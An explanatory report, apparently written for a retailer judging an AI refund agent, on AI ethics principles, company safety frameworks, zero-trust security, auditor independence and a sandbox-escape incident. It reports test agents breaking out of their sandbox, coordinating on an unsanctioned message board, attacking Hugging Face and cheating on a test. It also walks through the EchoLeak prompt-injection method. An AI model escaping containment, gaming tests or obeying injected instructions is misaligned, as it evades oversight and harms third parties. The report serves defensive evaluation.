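*Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019) gave reasons to expect such gaps. By then, at least 84 initiatives had published principles or similar statements for AI. These seemed to have converged on a set that closely resembled the four principles of medical ethics: respect for patients' autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm, and justice. The resemblance made the AI principles look credible, but Mittelstadt argues that medicine has four supports for its principles that AI development lacks.

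Doctors share an aim and have a duty to put their patients' interests first. The refund agent's vendor answers to its owners and to the retailer, but the retailer's customers lose money when the agent wrongly refuses a refund.

Medicine also has a long professional history, which has produced detailed norms about what a good doctor does. AI developers have no comparable tradition to draw on when deciding, for example, how to handle an agent that refuses too many honest customers.

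The third support is a set of proven methods for translating principles into practice. Hospital staff can take a difficult case to an ethics committee that has dealt with similar ones, but a developer told to make an agent fair has much less guidance.

Finally, medicine has strong legal and professional accountability. A doctor who seriously breaches the profession's norms can lose the right to practise, whereas a developer doesn't need a licence to work.

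Mittelstadt concludes that principles may be less successful in AI than in medicine, and that agreement on them hides deep political and normative disagreement. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* summarises how this happens: the principles become more abstract to accommodate everyone's views, until all sides can agree on a word such as "fair". The vendor can publish "fair" as a principle without deciding whether a fair refund policy, for example, applies the same rule to everyone or is more lenient with customers who can least afford the loss.

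The argument is sound within its limits, but its premises don't fully support its title. Principles don't guarantee ethical conduct in medicine either, and a lack of support for AI principles doesn't mean they have no effect. Some of the premises have weakened since 2019. The EU AI Act adds legal accountability, and company rules such as Microsoft's are at least an attempt at a method for putting principles into practice. The premise about common aims seems as strong as it was then.

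One reply is that principles are useful even if they guarantee nothing. *Resolving Ethics Trade-offs in Implementing Responsible AI* (2024) accepts that AI's differences from medicine may limit them, but suggests that they can establish norms, change what a profession values and give people a starting point for thinking about a particular system. Principles can also assign responsibility. Under its accountability principle, Microsoft requires named reviewers to approve an impact assessment before development starts, so it is possible to find out later who approved it. And once a company has published principles, people can criticize it for breaking them.

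This reply is compatible with Mittelstadt's view, since he denies only that principles are sufficient. It is also of limited use to the retailer, which has to decide before it buys, because the benefits come mostly after something has gone wrong or a critic has investigated.

### How well more specific promises hold up

If vagueness is the problem, companies should do better with more specific promises. Two studies have scored such promises, one on whether companies could show they had kept them and the other on how much they had promised.

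*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines eight commitments that the White House obtained from AI companies, most of them in 2023. The commitments covered matters such as testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting model weights (the files that contain a trained model) and reporting on safety. The researchers turned them into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored 16 companies on these, using only what the companies had disclosed by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every item independently and agreed on 75.6% of the scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

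The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed about a year after the others. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero and the average was 17%. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but its individual scores are consistent with 17%.) A company that scored zero may still protect its models well and say little about it, which is often sensible.

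Some of the high scores are equally hard to interpret. Companies averaged 92% on marking AI-generated images and audio, but half of the 16 make no models that produce either, so they met the commitment without doing anything. All 16 received a point for joining a forum for sharing safety information because they belonged to the same government-run consortium. Only OpenAI and Anthropic received one for sharing information with the government. Meta earned the point for protecting children by working with child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues credited constructive steps even when a company's other conduct worked against the commitment, because the commitment was too vague to support a stricter test.

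Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the frameworks that twelve companies had published after a 2024 summit in Seoul. A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy for managing catastrophic risks from its most advanced models, such as help with building biological weapons, and is more detailed than a statement of principles. The researchers, most of whom work at SaferAI, used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and responds to risks, and who is in charge. Each framework received between 0% and 100% on each criterion, with lower scores for wording such as "may consider".

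The totals ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. These scores are very low partly because the benchmark is meant to be ambitious. But a framework that combined the best provision on each criterion from the 12 frameworks would score 54%, so the companies could do much better by copying one another.

The threshold link was especially weak, with every framework scoring below 25% on defining how much risk the company would accept in terms that an outsider could verify. Companies tended to use words like "severe" and "acceptable" without defining them. Microsoft's material on Cowork has the same gap, but the harms these frameworks address could include mass casualties.

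A company's score depends heavily on what the researchers chose to assess. Microsoft scored 73% on its White House commitments but 18% on its framework, and Amazon scored 67% and 18%. Meta came slightly ahead of Google DeepMind in the SaferAI study, but another rating, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5% because it covered more than the frameworks. SaferAI also helped write the framework of the company G42, which came third. This doesn't make the score wrong, and the researchers disclose it and publish their reasons for every score.

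Wang and colleagues measured what companies disclosed about their conduct, and Stelling and colleagues measured what each company had written in a single document. Neither study tested an AI system. A company could get full marks for promising an outside audit and then hire an incompetent auditor, or for setting a capability threshold that is far too high. It could also break its promises. xAI committed in its framework to share evaluation results, but released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. A high score is therefore some evidence that a company has thought about risk and is willing to be held to its word, but it is almost no evidence of how often a particular agent pays the wrong person.

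### Keeping a promise by changing it

Suppose the refund agent's vendor tests it on 3,000 emails and finds 12 wrong refunds, or four in 1,000, when the limit is one in 1,000. At 50,000 emails a day, the agent would make about 200 wrong refunds daily. The vendor can make the agent conform by improving it, by raising the limit to one in 100, or by declaring that emails about partial deliveries, which caused most of the errors, are outside its intended use. But raising the limit leaves the retailer with the same 200 wrong refunds a day, and narrowing the intended use helps only if something stops those emails from reaching the agent.

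Microsoft's 2022 Standard allows for such changes. If a system cannot meet its release criteria, the team has to reassess the intended uses and update the documentation. For some sensitive uses, the company's Office of Responsible AI decides how to proceed, and the team must document any changes to the criteria. Revising the intended uses can be good engineering. Speech recognition that fails in a noisy factory may work well in an office, and the honest response is to tell customers not to use it in factories. But a statement that a product met its release criteria doesn't show whether the team changed those criteria along the way.

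Companies have changed their published promises too. Stelling and colleagues compared successive versions of two frameworks. In February 2025, xAI committed to having outsiders test its safeguards. By August, it said only that it "may" give outside testers access to fuller versions of its publications. xAI also removed specific capability thresholds that an earlier draft had set. Grok 4, released in July, exceeded those thresholds on cyber tests. The timing doesn't prove that xAI removed them for that reason, but under the draft it would have had to explain the result.

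Google DeepMind made its framework less specific between versions 2.0 and 3.0. In version 2.0, one threshold covered AI that substantially speeds up AI research, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate. Version 3.0 refers only to acceleration "from historical rates", which is much harder to check. Google DeepMind also replaced the names of three oversight councils with "appropriate governance function" and added a provision allowing it to consider how little risk a model adds to what competitors have already released.

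Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these changes, but they accept that a company may have learned that its first attempt was badly designed, or may have changed what it publishes but not what it does. In February 2026, Anthropic removed its framework's commitment to pause unilaterally and explained its reasons at length. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has argued for flexibility more generally, saying that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage if its competitors carry on with weaker safeguards. This is a serious point, but if every company measures itself against the others, they can all lower their standards together without breaking a promise.

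Even broad principles can change in this way. In February 2025, Google removed from its AI principles a list of applications it would not pursue, which had included weapons and surveillance that violates international norms. Its executives cited global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead its development. A weapons system that would have violated the old principles might now conform to the new ones.

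A buyer can guard against this by asking which version of a requirement applied when the vendor ran its test, what has changed since, and why. The best evidence is a threshold the vendor wrote down, with a date, before it saw the result.

Legal penalties help less than one might expect because, while they make promises more expensive to break, they also give companies a reason to promise less. California, for example, can fine a large AI developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own safety framework, although it is still unclear what would count as a violation.

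## Working out which harms a zero-trust platform can prevent

The vendor has given no details of its zero-trust platform. But a platform, unlike a value, does something definite to every request that passes through it, so the retailer can work out from the design which harms a well-built platform could prevent and which it could not.

### The path of one request

Zero trust checks every request because, as Rose and colleagues explain, the owner of a network should assume that intruders are already inside it. Each access decision should follow the rule of least privilege, which gives a user or program only the access its task needs. The subject is the person or program making a request, such as the refund agent, and the resource is what the subject requests access to, such as a database or a payment system.

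A policy enforcement point works as a gate in front of the resource, and a policy decision point determines whether the gate opens. The decision point has two parts: a policy engine, which makes the decision, and a policy administrator, which carries it out. A request takes this path:

1. The subject asks for a resource. The enforcement point holds the request and forwards it to the decision point.
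2. The policy engine compares the request with its records on the subject, the state of the machine that the request came from, the rules for the resource and current threats. Some engines require the request to meet every condition. Others calculate a score and compare it with a threshold.
3. If the engine approves, the policy administrator sets up credentials for the session and instructs the enforcement point to open the connection.
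4. The enforcement point monitors the connection, and closes it when the work is finished or the administrator withdraws permission.

Rose and colleagues compare this to airport security. Passengers go through a checkpoint and then move freely around the boarding area, where the airport trusts everyone to the level that the checkpoint established. The checkpoint can't enforce anything once passengers are past it. Zero trust puts a checkpoint as close as possible to each resource, to keep the area past the checkpoint small.

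### A wrong refund on a well-built platform

Suppose a customer writes that a €15 scarf was missing from her €155 order. The agent misreads the email and refunds all €155. It has to make three requests to do this.

The agent first requests read access to the mailbox. The engine confirms the agent's identity and its permission to read mail. The customer is not a subject, because she sent a message but did not request access to anything. The inputs that Rose and colleagues list for the engine do not include the text of her email.

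Next, the agent requests the order record. The engine checks that the agent's credential is valid, that its server runs approved, up-to-date software, and that the agent is allowed to read orders. All three checks pass, so the gate opens and the agent receives the record.

Finally, the agent asks the payment system to send €155. The engine repeats its checks and also compares the amount with the €200 limit if the vendor has written that limit into the access policy. The payment goes through and the retailer loses €140.

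Every check worked, but catching the mistake would have required comparing the email with the order, which is the job the retailer is buying the agent to do.

A more elaborate engine also considers the subject's recent history. In an example from Rose and colleagues, a human resources employee who normally opens 20 to 30 staff records a day triggers an alert by opening more than 100. Such an engine might catch a refund agent that suddenly paid ten times as many refunds as usual. It would probably miss one that had misread partial deliveries since its first day, because those errors would be part of its normal pattern.

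### Microsoft's Zero Trust for AI

Security companies have begun to adapt zero trust to AI agents. Microsoft's *New tools and guidance* announced a version called Zero Trust for AI in March 2026, with three principles:

- Verify explicitly: keep evaluating the identity and behaviour of agents, users and workloads.
- Apply least privilege: restrict access to models, prompts, plugins and data to what is needed.
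- Assume breach: design systems to withstand attacks such as malicious instructions and poisoned data.

Microsoft's planning workshop for zero trust covers 700 security controls in 116 groups. A vendor that cites the 700 controls is including some that aren't specific to AI, such as those for employees' devices and networks. Microsoft's *Advance Zero Trust for AI* (2026) explains that a company uses the workshop to turn its findings into a roadmap for the next 12 to 24 months, so a vendor that has completed the workshop may still have most of the work left to do.

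A separate assessment tool comes closer to providing evidence. It automatically examines the configuration of a company's Microsoft systems and the records of activity on them. In March it covered identity, devices, data and networks, and Microsoft announced checks for AI in June.

Microsoft documents seven AI checks. Four test whether people have to sign in to use an agent, whether access policies cover agents, whether those policies block agents that the system rates as high-risk, and whether each agent carries labels that policies can use, such as its approval status. The other three test whether each agent has a sponsor who answers for its continued use, whether it has a technical owner, and whether staff hold the roles that administer AI.

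These checks are sensible, and an agent with no owner could do damage for a long time before anyone stepped in. But the refund agent could pass all seven and still pay €155 for a missing scarf. Even the sign-in check is indirect. The software that hosts an agent enforces the sign-in, which Microsoft notes is "not directly observable from the directory", the system that stores identities, so the tool looks for traces in the last 30 days of sign-in logs. If it finds none, the agent's owner has to inspect the host. The directory has even less information about whether a refund was correct.

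The only behaviour that affects the risk rating is how an agent uses its access. The rating rises when an agent tries to access unfamiliar resources, signs in unusually often or repeatedly fails to gain access. A refund agent that makes mistakes still uses its usual resources at its usual rate, so the mistakes don't raise its rating.

Microsoft aims to go beyond these checks. It warns that overprivileged, manipulated or misaligned agents can act like "double agents", and its guidance includes logging and monitoring what agents do. A customer who followed all of that guidance would be more likely to notice wrong refunds.

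### Which harms the design covers

The table assumes that the vendor has implemented zero trust competently.

| Harm | In the refund example | What zero trust does | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen credentials | A thief uses an engineer's password to reach the payment system | Requires further proof of identity, checks the device and may detect unusual activity | Direct |
| Lateral movement | An intruder on the mail server tries to get into payments | Requires fresh permission for each resource | Direct |
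| Excess access | The agent can edit payroll records | Removes access that the agent's task does not need | Direct |
| Prompt injection | An email contains hidden instructions to pay the sender | Limits what the agent can reach, but does not identify whose instructions it is following | Partial |
| Wrong answers | The agent tells a customer that she is owed nothing when she is owed €60 | Nothing | None |
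| Harmful actions within granted authority | The agent refunds €155 instead of €15 | Limits the size of the harm if the permissions are narrow | Little |
| Misuse by an authorised user | A support manager approves refunds for friends | May flag an unusual pattern | Little |
| A model pursuing the wrong goal | The agent pays anyone who complains, to raise its satisfaction scores | Limits what the agent can reach | Little |

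A zero-trust platform does not prevent every instance of the harms it directly covers. Rose and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with valid credentials may still reach whatever the account is allowed to reach. A thief who has an engineer's password, phone and laptop may look exactly like the engineer to the platform.

Zero trust controls who may do what, but in each of the last four rows, a person or system with permission does the wrong thing. For an agent that answers 50,000 emails a day, these harms could easily do more damage than the ones zero trust can prevent, although a single successful intrusion might do more than a year of small mistakes.

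### The confused deputy

In a prompt injection attack, someone places instructions in material that a language model will read. Like credential theft, the attack starts with an outsider, but the agent then does the damage using its own valid permissions. The table therefore puts prompt injection between the harms that zero trust covers directly and those it barely covers.

The underlying problem is older than language models. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* recounts an incident from the 1970s at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code, and name a file to receive its debugging notes. The compiler also collected usage statistics, so Tymshare had given it permission to write in its own directory, where the company also kept its billing records. One customer named the billing file for the notes, and the compiler overwrote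 the records. The operating system allowed this because it checked the compiler's permission, which was valid.

The compiler worked for two parties and had authority from each. It used its own authority to write the statistics and should have used the customer's to write the notes, but it had no way to separate the two. Hardy's remedy was a capability, a token that both identifies a file and grants permission to use it. To have the notes written to the billing file, a customer would have needed a capability for that file, and would not have had one.

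Language models make this harder. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (UK National Cyber Security Centre, December 2025), David C explains that a developer can fix the structure of a database query in advance, so that nothing a visitor types can become a command. A language model, however, receives instructions and data as one stream of text and predicts what comes next. He therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" and doubts that anyone will ever fully prevent prompt injection. He advises designers to limit the damage with safeguards outside the model. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong tool.

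Rose and colleagues anticipated a similar threat in 2020. They warned that an attacker might trick a software agent that manages network security into doing a task that the attacker had no permission to do, and they listed this among the threats that a zero-trust network still faces.

David C favours a simple rule from an online discussion: when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. Applied strictly, the rule is awkward for the refund agent, because no customer has permission to pay herself a refund. While reading her email, the agent could only propose one. Conventional software could then confirm that the sender placed the order, that nobody has already refunded it and that the amount doesn't exceed the price, and send the money to the card she paid with. A successful injection would then get an attacker no more than a refund on their own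 order, which a customer can also try to get by lying.

A zero-trust platform can enforce rules like these, but someone has to write them for this business. A vendor could truthfully call its platform zero trust while letting the agent refund any order to any account.

### Limiting harm whatever its cause

The table arguably understates the value of security. An agent cannot misuse a permission it doesn't have, whether the cause would have been a thief, a misread email, a hidden instruction or a badly chosen goal. This is the best reason to treat security as evidence of safety. Restricting permissions is especially valuable for AI because a buyer can verify them without understanding the model, which is much easier than predicting how the model will respond to the next 50,000 emails.

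Without an overall limit, the refund agent could pay out €10 million in a day. If the payment system stops the agent's refunds once they reach €20,000 for the day, or 100 refunds of the maximum size, the worst-case daily loss falls by a factor of 500. The cap also gives the retailer a safety property that is easy to test. A tester can have the agent request €200 refunds on a copy of the system and check whether the 101st fails.

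The payment system has to enforce the cap. If the vendor only writes "do not refund more than €20,000 a day" in the agent's instructions, the limit depends on the model following them and keeping count, and the model can fail at either.

Even a well-enforced cap of €20,000 a day does little to limit losses from ordinary errors. An error rate of one email in 1,000 would use up at most half the cap each day. The duplicate-refund fault that went unnoticed for 28 days cost only €2,400 a day, which the retailer could easily mistake for normal business. The cap also applies to each day separately, so an agent that wasted the full amount every day for a year would cost €7.3 million.

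Legitimate refunds count towards the cap too. If 1,000 customers a day are owed an average of €40, the retailer needs to pay out €40,000, and a cap of €20,000 would stop half of it. The retailer could raise the cap to €60,000, which would still be far below €10 million, or have staff handle everything above €20,000. If it did neither, the cap would deny some customers money they were owed. An attacker who used up the day's cap by nine in the morning would also stop customers from getting their refunds.

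The cap can't prevent two of the harms that worry the retailer, which are wrongly refusing refunds and disclosing customers' orders. The agent needs no permission to refuse a refund, so taking permissions away can't prevent wrongful refusals. The agent can also read order histories and write emails, so it could reveal one customer's order to another without making a payment that the cap would limit. A different restriction would help prevent disclosure, such as letting the agent open only the records of the customer whose email it is answering.

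Least privilege can therefore be strong evidence for some safety properties and no evidence for others. The advertised claim doesn't show which, because NIST's zero-trust tenets limit privileges to those a task needs but let each organisation define the task. The retailer should ask what the agent's actual permissions and limits are, and which system enforces each one.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read an employee's emails and files, had a serious prompt-injection flaw in 2025. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack. An outsider could send an employee an email with instructions disguised as ordinary business text. If Copilot later drew on that email to answer a question, the instructions could lead it to write an answer that passed confidential material to the outsider, without the employee clicking on anything.

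The outsider never signed in or stole a password, so identity checks had nothing to reject. Copilot read only what the employee was allowed to read, but it was a confused deputy because it used the employee's authority to act for the outsider.

Aim Labs, the research group that found the flaw, reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. On 25 March, *Microsoft 365 Copilot Achieves ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Certification* (Bell, 2025) announced that an accredited certification body had certified the product's AI management system. Microsoft deployed the fix in May and disclosed the flaw on 11 June. Copilot therefore held the certificate for at least five weeks while it still had a flaw that Microsoft's security staff already knew about.

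This does not show that the certificate was wrong, because Microsoft handled the report much as a company with a good management system should. It corrected the fault on its own servers before the details became public, and customers didn't have to do anything. About four months is a long time to leave such a flaw open, but Microsoft made some of the repairs before May. Help Net Security's *Microsoft’s Copilot trust test* reports that auditors recertified Copilot in 2026 and found no failures to meet the standard. Still, a customer who took the 2025 certificate to mean that Copilot would keep files confidential would have been mistaken.

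There is no sign that the flaw harmed any customers. Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users* reports Microsoft's statement that no attackers accessed sensitive user data. In the vulnerability record published by GCVE (2025), an entry from the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, lists exploitation as "none". Customers would have had trouble checking this themselves, because the attack was designed to leave no sign of a leak that an employee could see. The evidence probably rests largely on Microsoft's own records, though Microsoft is best placed to know.

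EchoLeak also supports the case for least privilege, if designers apply it strictly enough. Reddy and Gujral say that mixing a stranger's email with internal files violates least privilege. Under David C's rule, Copilot could not have accessed those files while processing the stranger's email. This would make the assistant less useful, since employees often want answers that combine a supplier's email with their own company's documents.

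### The break-in of July 2026

In most products, security supports safety but is separate from it. When OpenAI tested how well its models could find and exploit software flaws, safety meant keeping every agent from reaching systems outside the test. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it relied on sandboxes, isolated environments that were supposed to keep the agents off the internet.

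The containment failed. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents reached the internet by exploiting previously unknown flaws in an internal service that supplied them with software packages. They then used credentials exposed online and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into parts of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, investigated on OpenAI's premises with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board. Roughly 700 took part in the attack (Washington Examiner, *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*, 2026).

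Some of the trouble began with actions the agents were permitted to take. OpenAI had given them a shared credential for the package service, and in May they used it to leave one another notes, without exploiting any flaw. An access check would have allowed this, because the credential was valid and the service was permitted. Sharing one credential among many agents is poor practice under zero trust, because it makes them harder to tell apart. But correcting this would not have been enough. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new work on 5 and 6 July and blocked the weaknesses it knew about. It resumed the tests on 7 July, and the agents began exploiting another flaw the next day.

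Monitoring partly worked. A security tool raised an alert on 27 June, and staff traced the activity to the test, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop it.

OpenAI draws separate lessons for security and for alignment (the work of getting models to pursue the goals their developers intend). On security, it concludes that least privilege, isolation and strong authentication "remain as vital as ever", but that nobody should assume that any one control is fully robust. It recommends several independent controls for each objective, so that an attacker has to defeat them all.

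The lessons on alignment concern why the agents tried to get out. OpenAI found that they were trying to cheat on the test, and that training had sometimes rewarded similar behaviour. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. In later preliminary experiments, OpenAI used the same test but gave the agents the instructions and surrounding software that it uses in its products. Their tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases.

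Both kinds of remedy matter, but neither looks sufficient. A hundredfold reduction would have left about seven of the 700 attackers, and one may be enough to breach a sandbox. According to researchers cited in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

The refund agent is much less dangerous. Nobody is asking it to hack anything, and the vendor would presumably leave its safeguards on, so the break-in can't be used to estimate how often such an agent would try to get around a limit. It does show that a sandbox or spending cap that contained one model may not contain a more capable one. The retailer would do well to put the refund cap in its own payment system, deny the agent permission to change that system's settings, and repeat the test whenever the vendor replaces the model.

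## Judging the auditor: independence, access and quality of evidence

The retailer's table lists two outside assessors: an accounting firm for the SOC 2 report and a certification body for the ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Before relying on either document, the retailer should find out who chose and paid the auditor, what the auditor could see, and what would have led the auditor to reach an unfavorable conclusion.

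### Who chose and paid the auditor

The vendor normally chooses and pays the auditor for SOC 2 reports and ISO certificates, and FedRAMP's outside assessors also work for the company they assess. This gives auditors a reason to be lenient, because a client who dislikes a finding can hire another auditor next year. Some of the best evidence on how much this matters comes from factories in India.

The state of Gujarat makes many industrial plants commission regular pollution audits, and the plants used to pick and pay their auditors. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan describe a two-year experiment they ran with the state's pollution regulator at 473 plants. They randomly chose about half of the plants for a new system, in which the researchers assigned auditors at random and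 paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other engineers then repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements, a step called back-checking. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, such as soot and dust. Independent measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and were more truthful under the new one, so the difference isn't only due to better auditors. Plants under the new system also polluted less, by about 0.2 standard deviations on average, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

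The researchers changed how auditors were chosen, paid and checked all at once, so the experiment can't show how much each change contributed. The back-checks may account for much of the effect. It is also easier to expose a false reading from a chimney than a generous opinion about whether a company's risk assessment is adequate. The 80% figure therefore doesn't carry over to software audits, but the same temptation exists there. TRUSTe, which sold privacy seals to websites, skipped many of the yearly checks it had promised.

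A retailer can rarely change who pays for a vendor's SOC 2 report, but it can recheck test results itself. Suppose a testing firm hired by the vendor reports that the refund agent handled 3,000 emails correctly. The retailer picks 100 of them at random and has its own staff work out the right refunds. If the firm had overlooked errors in 3% of the emails, the staff would have only about a 5% chance of finding none. This check would expose careless or dishonest testing, but it would usually miss a low error rate. If the firm had overlooked an error in one email in 1,000, a sample of 100 would reveal it only about 10% of the time.

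The retailer can also ask how long the vendor has used its auditor and why it left the previous one. If the vendor changed auditors right after a bad finding, the retailer would have reason to ask for the earlier report.

### What the auditor could see

Even an honest auditor can't reach a reliable conclusion without enough information. FedRAMP had this problem when it reviewed GCC High, a set of Microsoft cloud services for sensitive government data. In 2026, ProPublica reconstructed the review from internal memos, emails, meeting minutes and interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors.

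The Justice Department approved GCC High for its own use in early 2020, and FedRAMP's review began that April. The reviewers asked Microsoft for data-flow diagrams, which show how information travels between servers and where software encrypts and decrypts it. Without these diagrams, a reviewer can't tell whether an email crosses part of the network unprotected. Microsoft said that drawing them for every service was too difficult, so the reviewers asked it to start with Exchange Online, its email service. Months later, Microsoft sent a paper on its encryption strategy that didn't show where encryption began and ended.

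The outside assessors apparently had doubts too. A former reviewer told ProPublica that Coalfire and Kratos, the firms Microsoft had hired, both privately admitted to FedRAMP in 2020 that it was "difficult to impossible" to get what they needed for a proper assessment. FedRAMP had encouraged assessors to share in confidence any criticism they were unwilling to raise with their clients or put in official reports. This may have revealed problems that would otherwise have stayed hidden, but an agency reading the official assessment wouldn't learn about them.

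FedRAMP ended the review in October 2023. Its staff had spent 480 hours on it and held 18 technical sessions with Microsoft but still didn't have the diagrams. Microsoft objected, with support from the Justice Department. In 2024, a new FedRAMP director restarted the review with a different team, which managed to examine only two of the many services. The team reported problems with how Microsoft scanned for vulnerabilities and how quickly it fixed them, and a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture".

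FedRAMP authorised GCC High anyway, on 26 December 2024, with conditions and a cover report that warned of unknown risks. The team explained in its summary that a refusal would affect agencies already using the product. FedRAMP's rules had allowed agencies to adopt it during the review, so refusing became harder the longer the review lasted.

Microsoft says it provided "comprehensive documentation" throughout, fixed problems where possible, and has met the conditions of the authorisation. It also says it never received the 2024 team's criticism. John Bergin, who represented the company in the review, blames the lack of a standard for the diagrams. But the reviewers had given Microsoft a template, and they said Amazon and Google routinely supplied this level of detail.

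Kratos stands by its assessment, denies that it would ever approve a product it couldn't fully vet, and says Microsoft submitted all the diagrams FedRAMP required. Coalfire declined to comment. The General Services Administration, the agency that houses FedRAMP, didn't answer questions about GCC High, but says the audit system creates no inherent conflict of interest for auditors who meet ethical and contractual expectations, and that assessors should record problems as formal findings.

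The claim that the assessors had private doubts rests on one unnamed reviewer's account, which Kratos disputes. The evidence that FedRAMP itself lacked confidence is stronger, because ProPublica saw it in FedRAMP's documents. FedRAMP approved GCC High without knowing whether it was secure, which doesn't mean that it was insecure.

Microsoft acknowledges that the security plan it gave the Justice Department didn't mention foreign engineers, although the department restricts work on its systems to US citizens. Officials learned from ProPublica that engineers based in China were helping to maintain the systems. Microsoft says it had told Justice officials about foreign engineers before 2020, and it has since stopped using them on government systems.

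The retailer should ask the vendor what its auditors requested and didn't get. It should also settle its own questions before it connects the agent to live payments. After a year of use, with the old customer-service team gone, rejecting the agent would be as hard for the retailer as rejecting GCC High was for FedRAMP.

### What would have made the auditor say no

A buyer learns nothing from an auditor's approval if the auditor would have approved whatever the evidence. In March 2026, an anonymous writer made an accusation of this kind about Delve, a start-up whose software helps companies prepare for SOC 2 and ISO 27001 audits. The writer claims to have worked for one of Delve's customers.

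In *Delve*, DeepDelver (2026) alleges that Delve wrote auditors' conclusions in advance and that audit firms signed them with little or no checking. Delve allegedly also let customers accept ready-made evidence, including minutes of board meetings that never took place. DeepDelver admits that it adopted policies it knew were inaccurate, and that it kept quiet when these led to false answers to its own customers' security questions.

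Part of the case rests on a leaked Delve spreadsheet, which had been open to the public and contained links to customers' draft audit reports. DeepDelver compared the text of 494 SOC 2 reports from it. One sentence about security software appeared in 493 of them, and another with a grammatical mistake appeared in 492. Some drafts contained the auditor's tests and conclusions before the customer had described its system.

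The test results are more suspicious than the shared wording. The leak included 259 Type II reports, which cover a period of time. According to DeepDelver, all of them stated that there had been no security incidents, no significant changes in key staff and no departing customers, so the auditor couldn't test the controls for those events. Even if each company had a 95% chance of losing no customers during the period, which is generous for a start-up, the chance that all 259 lost none would be about one in 600,000, assuming the companies were independent of one another.

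Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims* denies the allegations. The company says it provides a draft, and licensed auditors then independently test the controls and issue the final report. It attributes the similar wording to standard frameworks and to templates that auditors supply, and says its ready-made minutes and policies are starting points for customers to edit. Customers can also bring their own auditor.

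The value of the final reports therefore depends largely on what the auditors did with the drafts. If they tested each company's controls and corrected the drafts, the identical text would be sloppy but fairly harmless. If they signed the drafts unchanged, the reports would be close to worthless. The leaked drafts can't show which they did.

Delve continued to deny fraud but offered customers free repeat audits and penetration tests, in which specialists try to break into a system. In a later statement, *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, its chief executive, Karun Kaushik, apologised to customers and admitted that the company had fallen short of its own standards as it grew. He said Delve was removing audit firms that didn't meet its standards and had halted any automation that interacted with audits.

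Kaushik also said an attacker had bought Delve's service under false pretences and copied internal data to use in a smear campaign. Even if that is true, stolen drafts can still be accurate evidence of what Delve produced. The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) reports that Y Combinator, the start-up accelerator that had backed Delve, quietly dropped it.

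The dispute drew more attention because of LiteLLM, a Delve customer whose software connects applications to language models. In March, attackers got malware into LiteLLM. Mercor, a start-up that works with OpenAI and Anthropic, then confirmed a major data breach through that attack (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). LiteLLM had described itself on its website as certified for SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001, according to TechInformed. Its chief executive, Krrish Dholakia, later announced in *LiteLLM + Vanta* that it would recertify through Vanta, another compliance company, and was looking for independent auditors. One lawsuit over the Mercor breach names both LiteLLM's developer and Delve as defendants.

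The malware doesn't prove that LiteLLM's audits were fake, because a software supply-chain attack can get past controls that an honest auditor has tested. In IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), IANS faculty member Jeff Brown points out that a SOC 2 Type II report "was never meant to be a security guarantee".

| What DeepDelver alleges | What Delve replies | What else is known |
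|---|---|---|
| Delve wrote the auditors' conclusions before they saw any evidence | Independent auditors test controls and issue the final reports | Delve acknowledges that it supplied draft reports |
| Reports for hundreds of customers were nearly identical | Frameworks and auditors' templates make overlap normal | The leaked files are drafts, so the final versions may differ |
| Customers passed audits with fabricated evidence | Templates are only starting points | Delve has since promised to label templates more clearly |
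| Audit firms approved reports without real checks | The firms are accredited and widely used | Delve has since said it is removing firms that fall below its standards |

Corporate Compliance Insights describes the allegations as unproven. Delve's defence is reasonable for lists of controls, since companies working to the same framework need similar ones, but much weaker for the auditors' tests. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* describes guidance from May 2026 for accountants who inspect other firms' audits. Under the guidance, a firm's SOC 2 audits don't meet professional standards if their reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical because the firm didn't adapt them to each client. The article doesn't mention Delve.

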